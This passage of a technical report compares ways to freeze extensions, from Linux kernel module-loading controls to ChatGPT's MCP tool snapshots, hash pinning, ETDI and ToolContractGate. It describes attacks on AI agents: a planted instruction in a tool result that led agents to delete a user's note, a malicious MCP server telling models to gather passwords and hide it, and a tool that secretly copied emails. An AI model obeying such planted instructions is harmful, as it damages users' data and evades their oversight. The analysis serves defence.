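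ModuleJail is weaker than a freeze against unauthorised extension in one respect. It blocks only the modules on a list, which it builds from the modules of the kernel running at the time. If an update later adds a module with a new name, ModuleJail won't block it until the administrator runs the script again. A freeze or an allowlist would block the new module by default.

Doekes wanted an allowlist without having to load everything on it first. The kernel runs a helper program to load modules automatically, and Doekes changed the setting for the helper's path to point to a script. The script uses a `modprobe` dry run to find which modules would be loaded. If any are not on the list of approved modules, it blocks the request and records it in the system log. Root can still load other modules by hand, which makes sense because the script is meant to stop people who are not yet root.

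One module often needs others, and these dependencies are easy to overlook. Buczek had tried a similar script but dropped it because it checked only the module that the kernel requested, not its dependencies. Buczek instead built an allowlist into `kmod`, the software that contains `modprobe`. Doekes's script checks every file in the proposed list, including the dependencies.

Doekes says the script was easy to write, but working out which modules to approve was tedious. OSSO's fleet, which ranges from storage servers to network switches, uses fewer than 600 modules, less than 10% of those available. The approved list therefore blocks most of the modules an attacker could otherwise load, although Doekes warns that those on it are not necessarily safe. With a single list for the fleet, an ordinary web server can still load modules that only a storage server needs. A freeze is stricter because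 it limits each machine to the modules it has already loaded.

Both methods treat use as a sign of need. ModuleJail assumes that every loaded module is necessary, and Doekes also started from observed use. OSSO's list includes the base module of the encryption interface behind Copy Fail under machines that test software, with the comment "why?" Doekes approved it anyway. Someone still has to check whether machines should be using the modules on an allowlist drawn up this way.

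Distributors could also leave rarely used modules off the disk. Böck proposed moving the IPsec modules into a separate package that people install if they need it, and estimated that this would have kept three of the recent exploits from affecting most systems. Someone replied that packages are too coarse, since nobody wants a separate package for every module (Openwall, 2026). But Valtteri Vuorikoski noted that OpenWrt, a Linux distribution for routers, has long packaged most drivers and protocols separately.

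### Restricting who can trigger a load

Gorlas (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] module*, proposed on 15 May that ordinary users should no longer be able to trigger automatic module loading. Under the patch, the kernel refuses an automatic load unless the process that caused it has a broad administrative capability. Gorlas wrote that this would have stopped both Copy Fail and Dirty Frag unless the vulnerable modules were built into the kernel or already loaded. A freeze has the same two exceptions, but the patch, unlike a freeze, still lets root load a module for a new device.

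The restriction is off by default. The code in Gorlas's *[PATCH 2/2] module* lets an administrator turn it on at boot or while the machine is running, and root can turn it off again. The help text in LKML's *[PATCH 1/2] module* acknowledges that the restriction inconveniences legitimate users. If an ordinary user needs a harmless module that isn't loaded, root has to load it by hand or add it to the list for the next boot.

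The kernel developer Sami Tolvanen thought the patch might be useful as an option and asked for Kees Cook's opinion. Cook replied on 10 June that the kernel already runs a security check on each automatic request, just before the check Gorlas had added, and that loading modules already requires a capability. Cook did not see what problem the patch solved. Gorlas answered two days later that this capability controls only direct loading. In Gorlas's test, a network service without the capability could still trigger an automatic load.

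Gorlas was right about the capability, since Copy Fail worked from an ordinary account. Cook's other objection is stronger, because the existing security check could enforce the same rule without adding a new one. Gorlas also mentioned that option in passing, but the discussion seems to have ended there, with no second version and no merge.

An earlier proposal, archived by Openwall (2017), also failed. One of its levels limited automatic module loading to privileged processes, and another disabled it for everyone until the next reboot. Doekes noted that the kernel has no such setting and that Linus Torvalds had apparently decided against it.

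The kernel already offers something close to the second level, however. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator can stop all automatic module loading by setting the path of the helper program to an empty string. Root can still load modules explicitly. On an Ubuntu server without `algif_aead` in memory, this setting would have blocked Copy Fail with one command and no new software. Root can reverse the setting, so it offers little protection against an intruder who already has root, but Copy Fail and Dirty Frag both start without root.

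The developers did make a narrower change. The Linux kernel documentation's */proc/sys/crypto/* (2026) says that from Linux 7.3 the interface behind Copy Fail accepts only a limited set of encryption algorithms by default, with a shorter list for unprivileged programs. An administrator can lift the restriction or disable the interface. Because the limit applies to the interface itself, it also covers kernels with the code built in, where restricting module loading could not have helped.

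### What keeps administrators from freezing

Doekes advised using `modules_disabled` if possible and the script otherwise. Before Copy Fail, OSSO had discussed locking down its kernels but had never worked out which modules it needed.

*Dirty-frag mitigation*, a thread on the forum of the desktop distribution EndeavourOS, describes a machine that failed to boot after its user disabled module loading in a settings file to protect it from Dirty Frag. The system applied the setting before it had loaded the module for VFAT, the file system on the partition that holds the boot files, so it could not mount that partition. Removing the line from the settings file solved the problem. Others in the thread recommended installing a patched kernel instead, and one pointed out that it was already available.

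The mistake is easy to make, because administrators who follow a security compliance rule published by ATO Pathways would put the setting in the same directory that the EndeavourOS user chose. The rule includes a warning to load all necessary modules first. It lacks the usual kind of automatic fix because applying the setting during installation disrupts both installation and boot.

Waiting until the end of boot to disable module loading doesn't always help, because some machines never clearly finish booting. Doekes gives the example of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which software starts and stops containers as needed. One of those containers may run Ceph, a storage system that needs its own kernel module. If the administrator disables module loading when the machine seems ready and Ceph starts a minute later, the module can't load. Vuorikoski expected container users to be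 the most unhappy if modules stopped loading on demand, since some network tunnels and proxies rely on the host to load the modules they need.

New hardware causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A reader quoted in Slashdot's *Sysadmin Creates 'ModuleJail' To Automatically Blacklist Unused Kernel Modules* objected that a webcam would not work if it was not connected when ModuleJail made its list. ModuleJail has a desktop profile that keeps video and audio drivers available, and an administrator can add exceptions. With `modules_disabled`, the webcam's owner has to reboot. A freeze therefore causes the least trouble on a server whose hardware and services rarely change.

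### Security fixes that arrive as modules

A freeze does not prevent ordinary kernel updates, because these need a reboot anyway. Ubuntu can install a corrected kernel automatically within a day of its release, but the machine keeps running the old one until it reboots.

Live patches correct a running kernel without a reboot by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a new version of it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch*, they come as kernel modules, and the kernel starts using the new code when the module loads. So a new live patch cannot load when `modules_disabled` is set to 1.

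Live patches are meant for machines that people are reluctant to restart, such as those running long scientific computations or carrying heavy traffic at peak times. Some of these machines also suit a freeze, because they run the same services for months, so their administrators have to choose between the two protections. A freeze protects against unknown flaws in modules that are not loaded, while a live patch can repair a known flaw in code that is in use. If the flaw is in the core of the kernel, a frozen server remains vulnerable until it restarts, even if a live patch was ready on the first day.

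A signature requirement avoids this conflict because the kernel can accept a live patch that the distributor has signed and still refuse unsigned code. But it would also accept the distributor's signed copy of `algif_aead`, which contains the flaw. Combining signatures with Doekes's script would address both problems, since the script checks automatic requests but lets the administrator load a live patch by hand.

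### Modules that nobody can remove

In the oss-security discussion of Copy Fail, Reid Sutherland argued that any well-qualified engineer compiles a server's kernel without module support. Swartz agreed that such a kernel is "slightly safer" for people who can do without modules. May defended modules in reply to Sutherland, pointing out that the vulnerable module often wasn't loaded, so administrators only had to block it. On May's machines it was loaded only where May had tested the exploit, and it was easy to unload there.

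May's argument depends on being able to remove a module from a running kernel, which `modules_disabled` prevents. Ubuntu's instructions for Dirty Frag are to block the modules from loading in future, unload them, and then check whether this worked. The unloading step always fails on a frozen machine.

How much this matters depends on whether the module is loaded and in use when the flaw becomes known. If it is not in memory, the frozen machine is already safe. If a program is using it, even an unfrozen machine cannot unload it until the administrator stops the program or reboots. The freeze does harm when the module is in memory but idle. Suppose a server loaded `esp4` at boot for a VPN that the company has since closed. An administrator can remove the module from an unfrozen machine in seconds, but on a frozen one the vulnerable code stays in memory until the next reboot.

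This case becomes more common when administrators load every module they might need before setting the switch, to avoid a failure like the one on EndeavourOS. The 2017 proposal avoided the problem by restricting only automatic loading. According to its description, an administrator could still unload a bad version of a module and load a better one without rebooting.

If removal were still allowed, an intruder with root access could unload a module that monitors the system. But blocking additions doesn't require blocking removal, so a freeze on an AI system's tools could block additions and changes while still letting the administrator withdraw an approved tool as soon as someone finds a fault in it.

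## ChatGPT workspaces: approved tools kept as a frozen snapshot

OpenAI's ChatGPT already has a freeze of roughly this kind. Organisations can buy ChatGPT as a shared workspace on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, and administrators decide which outside tools members may use. When an administrator approves a connection to an MCP server that the organisation chose itself, ChatGPT stores a copy of the tool definitions and keeps using it, whatever the server offers later. The freeze applies only to additions and changes, so an administrator can still switch off an approved connection at any time.

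OpenAI calls a connection to an outside service an app, and each tool in it an action. A custom app connects to a server that the organisation chose and OpenAI has not vetted. A plugin is a package that can combine apps with skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks. The menus changed several times in 2026. OpenAI replaced its app directory with a plugin directory in July, and the controls moved to a new administrators' console on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The older page remains as "Manage Legacy Apps".

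### From draft to snapshot

Suppose the office with the meeting assistant uses ChatGPT Enterprise, and the head of IT wants to connect it to the calendar supplier's server. OpenAI's current help page, *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, describes the steps. Someone enters the server's address, sets up the sign-in and accepts a risk warning, and ChatGPT then fetches the list of tools. On Enterprise and Edu, administrators can let selected members do this, but on Business only administrators can.

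The app is now a draft. Its creator opens a conversation and tries different requests, including some that change data, such as moving a meeting.

Only an administrator or owner can publish the app to the workspace. On Enterprise and Edu, they can choose in the publishing window which actions to allow and which groups of staff may use the app. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for checking that the server is safe.

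From then on, ChatGPT uses what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs. If the supplier adds "delete_event" the next day, nobody in the office can use it. The head of IT has to press a Refresh button to fetch the current list. New actions appear switched off, and changes to existing actions appear as a comparison of the old and new text. If the supplier has added an instruction to copy every message to an outside address, the comparison shows it, but someone has to read the comparison to notice.

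The help page lists this comparison and the choice of individual actions under the controls for Enterprise and Edu. Business administrators can also refresh the list. According to an earlier help page quoted in *Incorrect UI path in Apps SDK docs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a published Business app could not be updated and had to be created again, but the user who had asked the question then found a Refresh button in another menu.

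An administrator can lift this freeze with a few clicks, whereas reversing the Linux switch requires a reboot. The snapshot therefore protects the workspace against changes by the supplier, but not against a careless administrator or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. It also doesn't cover drafts. An employee whom an administrator has allowed to create them can connect a server that nobody else has looked at and use its tools in private tests.

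### What can still change under the snapshot

The snapshot contains only the tools' definitions, so the supplier can still rewrite the code behind "read_calendar", and the assistant will use the new version at the next call. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a guide for developers of public plugins, describes the same gap for those plugins: "Server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them."

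This gap is also useful for repairs. A supplier who finds a security flaw in the server's code can fix it for every customer within minutes, as long as the inputs stay the same. A comparable fix to a frozen Linux kernel would require a reboot.

The snapshot doesn't restrict how the model uses an approved tool either. OpenAI has a separate control for this, which its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) calls parameter constraints. For example, an Enterprise administrator can limit the recipient field of an email tool to the company's own domain. Unlike a freeze, that would block the attack through a malicious calendar invitation. But if the assistant has to write to clients, someone has to maintain a longer list of permitted domains.

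The model is also outside the snapshot. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI started to bring GPT-6 to ordinary chats in eligible Enterprise workspaces, under an existing model setting and without a new preview period for administrators. Administrators could turn it off, but if they did nothing, a newer model could start using tools they had approved with an older one in mind. By contrast, Enterprise and Edu administrators had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol before it could be used in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or in Work, its agent for longer tasks.

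There seem to be no published figures on how much unauthorised extension the snapshot prevents. OpenAI's help pages, for instance, do not include the number of changes administrators rejected after a refresh. The case for the snapshot is based on its design, which should reliably block new tools and changed definitions in custom apps until an administrator approves them.

### Three settings for actions added later

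Most workspaces also use ready-made apps from OpenAI's directory, such as those for Slack or Google Drive, and these gain actions too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes (2026), administrators have been able to choose what happens to new actions since 20 April. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists the three options as "Enable all new actions", "Only enable new read actions" and "Disable new actions", but some apps don't offer this choice.

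Under the first option, a workspace enables all new actions, so its tools are never frozen. On 19 June, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could join Slack channels, create reminders, upload files and update a user's Slack profile. Additions like these become available in such a workspace without any decision by its administrator, although Slack may still ask for extra permissions. Uploading files matters most here because it gives the assistant another way to pass on what it has read.

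Under the second option, all four of those actions would have waited, because each changes something. New actions that only read data become available immediately. This is safer, but new read actions still extend what an app can do. An app that could search project notes and can now search salary records has much more access, even if it can't alter either. Some read actions also send data out, since a web search passes the search terms to another company. The option also depends on correct labels. OpenAI's review requirements define what counts as read-only and list wrong labels among the common reasons for rejecting a plugin, so the labels in the directory get at least some checking.

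The third option is the closest to a freeze, because an administrator has to enable every new action by hand. It doesn't affect actions that are already enabled.

According to the whitepaper, an administrator who ticks both "Read actions" and "Write actions" for an app also turns on automatic approval of all later actions. Ticking only "Read actions" does the same for later read actions. An administrator who ticks both boxes because the current list looks harmless has therefore also approved whatever the developer adds later. OpenAI explains that the options reduce work for teams that want their apps to stay current. That is reasonable, but administrators who want a frozen list have to choose it deliberately.

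None of the three options mentions changes to existing actions. This makes no difference for custom apps, because the snapshot holds such changes back. For plugins in the public directory, OpenAI now uses what it calls continuous review. It regularly fetches the tools from each developer's server and compares them with the published definitions. A new or changed tool goes live once it passes automated checks, and until then users keep the old definition. A deleted tool disappears as soon as a scan detects the deletion. An email tool from the directory could therefore get a new description even in a workspace that disables new actions, if the description passes OpenAI's checks.

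The table shows what this means for each kind of app, as inferred from OpenAI's documentation and not from tests. For directory apps, "available" means available after OpenAI's own checks, except in the last row.

| Change after approval | Custom app | Directory app, all new actions enabled | Directory app, only new read actions enabled | Directory app, new actions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
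| New tool that reads data | Waits for a refresh | Available | Available | Waits for an administrator |
| New tool that changes data | Waits for a refresh | Available | Waits for an administrator | Waits for an administrator |
| New definition of an approved tool | Waits for a refresh | Available | Available | Available |
| New code behind an approved tool | Available | Available | Available | Available |

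New uses of a general-purpose tool and changes of model are possible in every column.

People could confuse the settings for new actions with another workspace setting, which controls when ChatGPT asks the user before it acts. That setting ranges from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", which is available only for some individual apps. It applies to each call, whereas the settings for new actions determine whether a new action is available to call at all. It covers only ordinary conversations. For workspace agents, which staff can build and run on a schedule, the person who builds the agent decides when it has to ask.

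### When the app and the snapshot no longer match

When a supplier changes a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition from the snapshot. OpenAI distinguishes changes that may leave existing calls working from changes that break them. If the email tool gains an optional field for attachments, calls in the old form may still work, but the office can't use the new field until the next refresh. If the calendar supplier renames the required "date" field to "start_date", ChatGPT keeps sending "date", and the calls fail until an administrator refreshes the actions.

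OpenAI states that administrators get no notice when an app needs review and that the error messages don't suggest an update. In the office, an employee would have to notice that the calendar has stopped working, guess that an outdated snapshot is the cause, and report it to the head of IT. Every such change has to wait for the head of IT, who may not know about it.

In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed reports that existing users have to reconnect an app after each new version, but ChatGPT doesn't tell them. For the user, the app "simply stops working", and the developer gets the support requests. The reply in the thread describes this as a known limitation caused by the frozen snapshot. One developer's complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's help page confirms that ChatGPT doesn't notify users.

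OpenAI could fix much of this without loosening the freeze by emailing the administrator whenever the server's tool list differs from the snapshot. There would still be a delay between the email and the review.

Developers can avoid broken calls by keeping the old version of each tool working. A reply in another forum thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, says that teams generally add new tools and leave the old ones in place for two or three more versions. Old tools in custom apps could be needed for longer, because a supplier with fifty corporate customers may have to support fifty snapshots of different ages and can't make customers press Refresh.

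### Why the public directory gave up its snapshots

Public plugins used to have a stricter rule. OpenAI stored a plugin's tool definitions at submission and served exactly those after approval, so even a small correction required a new version and a new review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had changed one tool's description after publication and could not get the change to appear by reconnecting or reinstalling the plugin. jbrodriguez was told that this was expected and that the change needed a new draft, another scan and another review.

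One developer in the thread about versioning waited about two weeks for approval of an update with new tools. Someone evidently on OpenAI's staff replied that submissions had increased greatly and that extra reviewing capacity would take another two to three weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, the new tools were already running on the developer's server, but ChatGPT's users couldn't call them.

Continuous review removes most of this wait. OpenAI scans each server daily, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, and developers can request a scan right after a change. Each tool passes or fails separately, so one rejected description doesn't delay the other tools. A developer who disagrees with a finding can appeal to the review team, but automatic updates pause in the meantime. New versions of the plugin's skills and its directory entry still go through the older review.

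OpenAI doesn't give its reasons for replacing the freeze and human re-approval with an automated check that leaves the list open to changes. The check may catch an obviously malicious instruction in a description, but it can't take into account that a particular company approved the plugin on the understanding that it would never delete anything. Only that company's administrator knows this, which is a good argument for keeping the manual refresh for custom apps even though it is slower.

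### Codex has a separate lock

Freezing the tools in ChatGPT does not freeze them in Codex, which runs in a terminal, a code editor or OpenAI's own app. According to the whitepaper, ChatGPT's controls for custom MCP connections do not directly govern those uses of Codex. Organisations instead use a managed requirements file, `requirements.toml`, which OpenAI can distribute to the staff's copies of Codex. The file can control which MCP servers people may enable, how much Codex may do without asking, and whether it may search the web.

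This is an allowlist of servers. It blocks unapproved servers, but an approved server could still add a tool unless the administrator uses another control. For a company whose programmers use Codex every day, this list may matter more than the snapshot in ChatGPT.

### How other hosts handle approval

Most open-source hosts have a weaker default than ChatGPT. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a person has to approve a destructive tool call, such as deleting files, sending a message or moving money. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't specify whether the host or the server has to ask. The host can ask before it forwards a call, and the server can send a question for the host to show the user, if the host supports this.

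For the hosts, the researchers chose 41 popular open-source projects, made up of 25 finished applications and 16 software kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary tool call through each project's source code under default settings. A second agent from a different vendor repeated this for 20 of the projects and reached the same result every time. Thirty-two of the 41 had no approval step, including all 16 kits. Seven asked for approval before ordinary calls. Of the other two, Qwen Code let a language model decide, and the command-line version of Codex asked unless the server had labelled the tool as harmless in certain ways, so a server could avoid the approval request by changing the label.

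For the servers, the researchers took 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 most popular and 800 at random. A program searched them for tools that looked destructive. Two language models then classified a sample of 366 tools, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 destructive ones. In 40 repositories that the researchers had listed in full, the search program had missed 83% of the destructive tools, so they corrected their estimate for this. They concluded that about 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), including about 20% that carry a warning label.

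Yao and colleagues then paired each sampled tool with each host. A destructive call would run without anyone's approval in 60.7% of the pairs with applications and 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts. The result depends heavily on which hosts were sampled. When they added seven closed-source applications, which did not include ChatGPT and which they judged from documentation, the share for applications fell to 47.5%.

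These figures describe default settings and combinations of software. They don't measure how often real users are exposed, since a company may have turned approval on, and some hosts have far more users than others. The classification came mostly from language models, although two people who checked 60 of the tools largely agreed with it. The study didn't measure whether hosts freeze their tool lists, but it shows that in many hosts a freeze would have to protect users without a person also approving calls. If such a host accepts changes to the list, a tool that a supplier adds can run without anyone having seen the tool or the call.

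The researchers' live test also shows an attack that a freeze would not stop. They connected agents built with four of the kits to a small notes server and asked them to list the notes and delete an old one. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note, named "tax records 2025". One of the five inexpensive models tested never followed the instruction, but the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. The deletion tool had been on the server from the start and its definition never changed, so a frozen snapshot would have prevented none of these deletions. If the host had asked the user to approve each deletion, and the user had read the requests, all of them could have been prevented.

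That condition is serious because the questions would be frequent. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host asked about each tool without a label marking it as read-only or non-destructive, the share of destructive calls without approval would drop to 5.4%. But in the applications, users would also be asked about 82.6% of the tools that the program had flagged but that were not destructive, up from 32.5%. A snapshot requires far fewer decisions because an administrator reviews each change once for the whole workspace. The number depends on how often suppliers change their tools.

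## Tools that changed after approval, and the hash check meant to catch them

ChatGPT's snapshot protects a workspace against suppliers who change the definition of an approved tool. Two incidents from 2025 involved other kinds of change. In one, a code editor still treated a tool server as approved after someone had replaced the command that started it. In the other, an email tool began sending copies of users' messages to a stranger after an update that left the tool's definition unchanged.

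### Cursor: approval that stayed with a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Programmers can connect it to MCP servers running on their own computers through a configuration file in the project folder. The file lists each server's name, the command that starts it and any arguments for that command. Teams usually share project folders through a common repository, so one person's change to the file reaches everyone. Cursor prompted the user to approve a new server the first time they opened a project that listed it.

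Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor linked this permission only to the server's name. In their demonstration, an attacker adds an entry with a harmless command that prints text, and the victim approves it. The attacker then keeps the name but changes the command to one that opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. Cursor runs the new command every time the victim opens the project, without asking for approval again.

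The victim had approved one command, but a different one ran, because Cursor was in effect using an allowlist of names. This extended what the system could do by far more than one new tool, because the command ran with all the user's permissions, often on a machine that holds source code and passwords for cloud services.

The repository records every edit to the file, so a colleague could have noticed the change, but people who download their team's latest work each morning rarely read the configuration files in it. Cursor could have detected the change more easily, because it read the file whenever the project opened and could have compared it with the approved text. Since version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, it has asked for approval again after any change. Charikov and colleagues found that even an added space triggers this request.

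A freeze would have stopped this attack if it covered the command and its arguments. A freeze on tool definitions alone would have come too late, because the host runs the hostile command to start the server before it can request a list of tools. Even the repaired check wouldn't catch an attacker who edits a script that the approved command runs, because the configuration entry stays the same.

There is no sign that anyone used the flaw in a real attack, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its 4 August assessment. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to write to the shared repository, or some way to change files on the victim's machine.

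### postmark-mcp: one added line

The second incident did affect users. Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, had published an MCP server with four tools, including two for sending email, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone else copied the code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line, which added a hidden recipient to every email.

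People who installed the package had approved a tool that sends email through Postmark, and many of them probably thought Postmark had written it. The update changed only the code. The assistant still called the same tool with the same inputs and got the same confirmation, so neither the model nor the user had any reason to be suspicious. The other recipients couldn't see the extra address, but it appeared in the email logs, and anyone who compared the code of the two versions would have found the new line. Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version for changes in its behaviour.

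The number of stolen emails is uncertain. Koi Security estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and assumed that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls the calculation a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) puts total downloads at about 1,643, and one organisation can account for several of them.

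Koi's description of the attack as a slow abuse of trust doesn't fit ThaiCERT's dates for this package, although a tool could be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, as Koi warns. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, all fifteen clean versions appeared within about two days. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's disclosure to 25 September, so a company that waited two weeks before installing any new package or version would have avoided the attack. The same rule would also have delayed security fixes.

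Freezing the tool definitions would not have stopped the theft. Pinning the package version would have protected anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier, but someone who first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned the malicious version. The developer later deleted the package from npm, which did not remove the copies already on users' machines. A pinned copy of the malicious version would have kept leaking emails until its owner removed it.

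The users' first mistake, before the update, was installing a package that was never genuine. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and Semgrep points out that the official version from GitHub would have kept users safe. A freeze preserves whatever someone approved, including a tool from the wrong publisher.

### Recording a hash and comparing it

A malicious change to a tool after its approval is known as a rug pull, but writers define the term differently. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (April 2025), which announced a security scanner, uses it for unauthorised changes to tool descriptions. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) also includes changes to what the tool does, which data it uses and which permissions it needs. The postmark-mcp update is a rug pull only in this wider sense, whereas the usual defence, a hash check, protects against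 changes to the description.

Suppose the head of IT approves the office assistant's email tool. The same tool definition can arrive with its fields in a different order, so the host first puts it into a standard form, for example by sorting the fields. It then hashes the result and stores the hash somewhere the tool server can't write to. The host should also keep the definition itself, since nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash.

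Each time the host connects and fetches the list of tools, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, the host passes the definitions to the model. If one differs, the host withholds that tool and shows the head of IT the old and new text. If the head of IT approves the change, the host replaces the stored hash. Otherwise the tool stays blocked. The host must also block any tool that has no stored hash.

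How much the hash check catches depends on what goes into the hash. Suppose the hash is the sum of all the letters, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on through Z as 26. The email tool's description, "Send an email", adds up to 97. Its input fields, "to", "subject" and "body", add up to 161, so the whole definition comes to 258. If the supplier then adds an input field called "bcc", worth 8, a hash of the whole definition changes to 266, but a hash of only the description stays at 97 and misses the change.

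| What the host hashes | At approval | After the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 97 | 97 | Match, so the host accepts the tool |
| Description and input fields | 258 | 266 | Mismatch, so the host blocks the tool |

The sum would be useless against an attacker, who could reword the text until the total came out the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But no hash function can detect a change in text that the host didn't hash.

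The new field lets the assistant send copies that other recipients don't see. It may also include explanatory text, such as an instruction to always enter a certain address. Kosman (2025) warned in *Poison everywhere* that earlier research had focused too narrowly on descriptions, since attackers can use any part of the input format. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal learning project, jkelly-dev1 reports that a pin covering only what the approval window shows catches one change out of eight.

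No standard defines what the hash should cover. FastMCP, a software kit for building MCP servers, leaves the choice to each application, because some need to track only the input format and others the description or version as well. Code from another kit, Vercel's AI SDK, reproduced by Socket, hashes the description, input format and title, but leaves the application to store the hash and decide how to handle a mismatch. Two companies that say they pin their tools may therefore have different protection.

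If the hash covers everything in a tool's definition, the check also stops for harmless changes. In an example from ai-tool-guard, a package that performs such checks, a database tool gains a field for sorting its results. The hash no longer matches, and the user is supposed to review the change and pin the tool again. The hash shows only that something changed, so a person has to judge whether it matters. Whether people will keep reading the changes depends on how often this happens across real servers.

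### A server that waits for the fourth request

In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a malicious server that targeted hosts that check tools too early or too briefly. It offered two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally while the server counted each client's calls. After three calls, it started returning different tool definitions, with instructions to search the user's machine for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user.

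A reviewer who tried the tools once or twice would have found nothing wrong. The hash check still works because the host stores a hash of the harmless definition and detects any later change to it, so the reviewer doesn't have to recognise malicious text. But the host has to repeat the comparison whenever it fetches the tool list. If it checks only on connection and then accepts an updated list during the session, the new instructions reach the model.

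The server also placed its instructions in prompts, which are ready-made texts that MCP servers can offer alongside tools. A host that hashes only tool definitions would miss these instructions. Ignoring every tool list after the first would keep out new tool definitions for that session, but it would not keep out the prompts.

The campaign seems to have had little success. One GitHub account submitted 23 proposed changes to other people's projects in 74 minutes, most of them adding the server to a configuration file. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them. Fogel recommends storing a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and requiring new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions.

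### ETDI: signed and versioned definitions

A hash check detects changes after approval but doesn't help with the first approval, because the host has no earlier version to compare against. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed extension to MCP, adds signatures to address this. The supplier uses a private key to sign the complete definition, including the version number and the permissions the tool requires. The host checks the signature with the supplier's public key before it shows the tool to anyone.

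If the host has no record of a tool, it asks the user to approve it. If the tool has a newer version number than the approved one, the host asks again. If the number is the same, the host compares hashes, and if they differ, it warns of tampering and asks for approval again. If the version is older, the host also gives a warning, because an attacker might bring back an old version with a known flaw. Bhatt and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether to block older versions.

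ETDI could have prevented the impersonation of Postmark only if Postmark had signed its server and users' hosts had required Postmark's key. The person who published the copy could have signed it with another key, and that signature would have been valid. ETDI would not have caught the later update, because the added line did not change the tool's definition.

The rug pull example in *ETDI* has the same problem. A user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that may access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the supplier changes the tool's code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. The name and version number stay the same. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest supplier won't issue one. If the tool's definition is also unchanged, the signature and hash still match.

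Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the API contract, which formally describes the requests a service accepts and the answers it returns. A supplier who changed the contract would then have to issue a new version. The hash helps when the inputs or outputs change, but the wallpaper tool could steal documents without changing either. In that case, it would be better for the operating system to enforce the approved permissions, which didn't include reading documents.

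### ToolContractGate: ten checks and a benchmark to match

A host can check a tool at every call, not only when it fetches the tool's definition. In *ToolContractGate*, Gupta (2026) built a program that compares each call with a stored contract for the tool. The contract refers to an approved file in OpenAPI, a common format for describing online services.

The program makes ten checks. It looks for a contract, then checks that the version, tool name, permissions and input format match it. It uses a hash to confirm that the OpenAPI file is the approved one. It also checks whether the call declares stronger side effects than the contract allows, such as deleting data when only reading is permitted, and whether it lacks a required confirmation. The last two checks concern the size of the request and how sensitive it is for record-keeping. Depending on the result, the program recommends that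 the host allow the call, allow it with a warning, hold it for review or block it.

Gupta tested this on 45 invented cases, 35 with a fault and 10 without. The full program flagged all 35 faults, recommending a block for 29, review for 3 and a warning for 3. It flagged none of the other 10 cases. Checking only the input format caught 8 of the 35.

These numbers follow largely from how Gupta built the benchmark. Each fault is of a kind that one of the ten checks looks for, such as a wrong tool name or a missing permission. A perfect score therefore shows that the program meets its specification, but measuring how many real faults it would catch would require cases from people who didn't know the checks or from records of actual use. The comparison with input-format checks also depends on the mix of faults. Eight of the 35 concern the input format, and the simpler method would have looked much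 better on a benchmark with twenty such faults.

The benchmark also doesn't test the hash check. It contains no case with an altered OpenAPI file, so the program scored 35 out of 35 with the check turned off as well. In a separate test, Gupta edited an approved file while the program was running, and the program's decisions didn't change until it was restarted, because it computes the hash only at startup. The ten safe cases are also too few to measure the rate of false alarms. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary calls, zero false alarms in ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 26%.

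The benchmark is still useful as a test of the software, and it shows that an input-format check can't replace checks on names, versions and permissions. Gupta acknowledges that a call to a tool that falsely declares itself read-only would pass. The program also skips the side-effect check if a call doesn't declare any side effects, and it only returns a recommendation, which the host has to enforce.

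### When the answers change and the version does not

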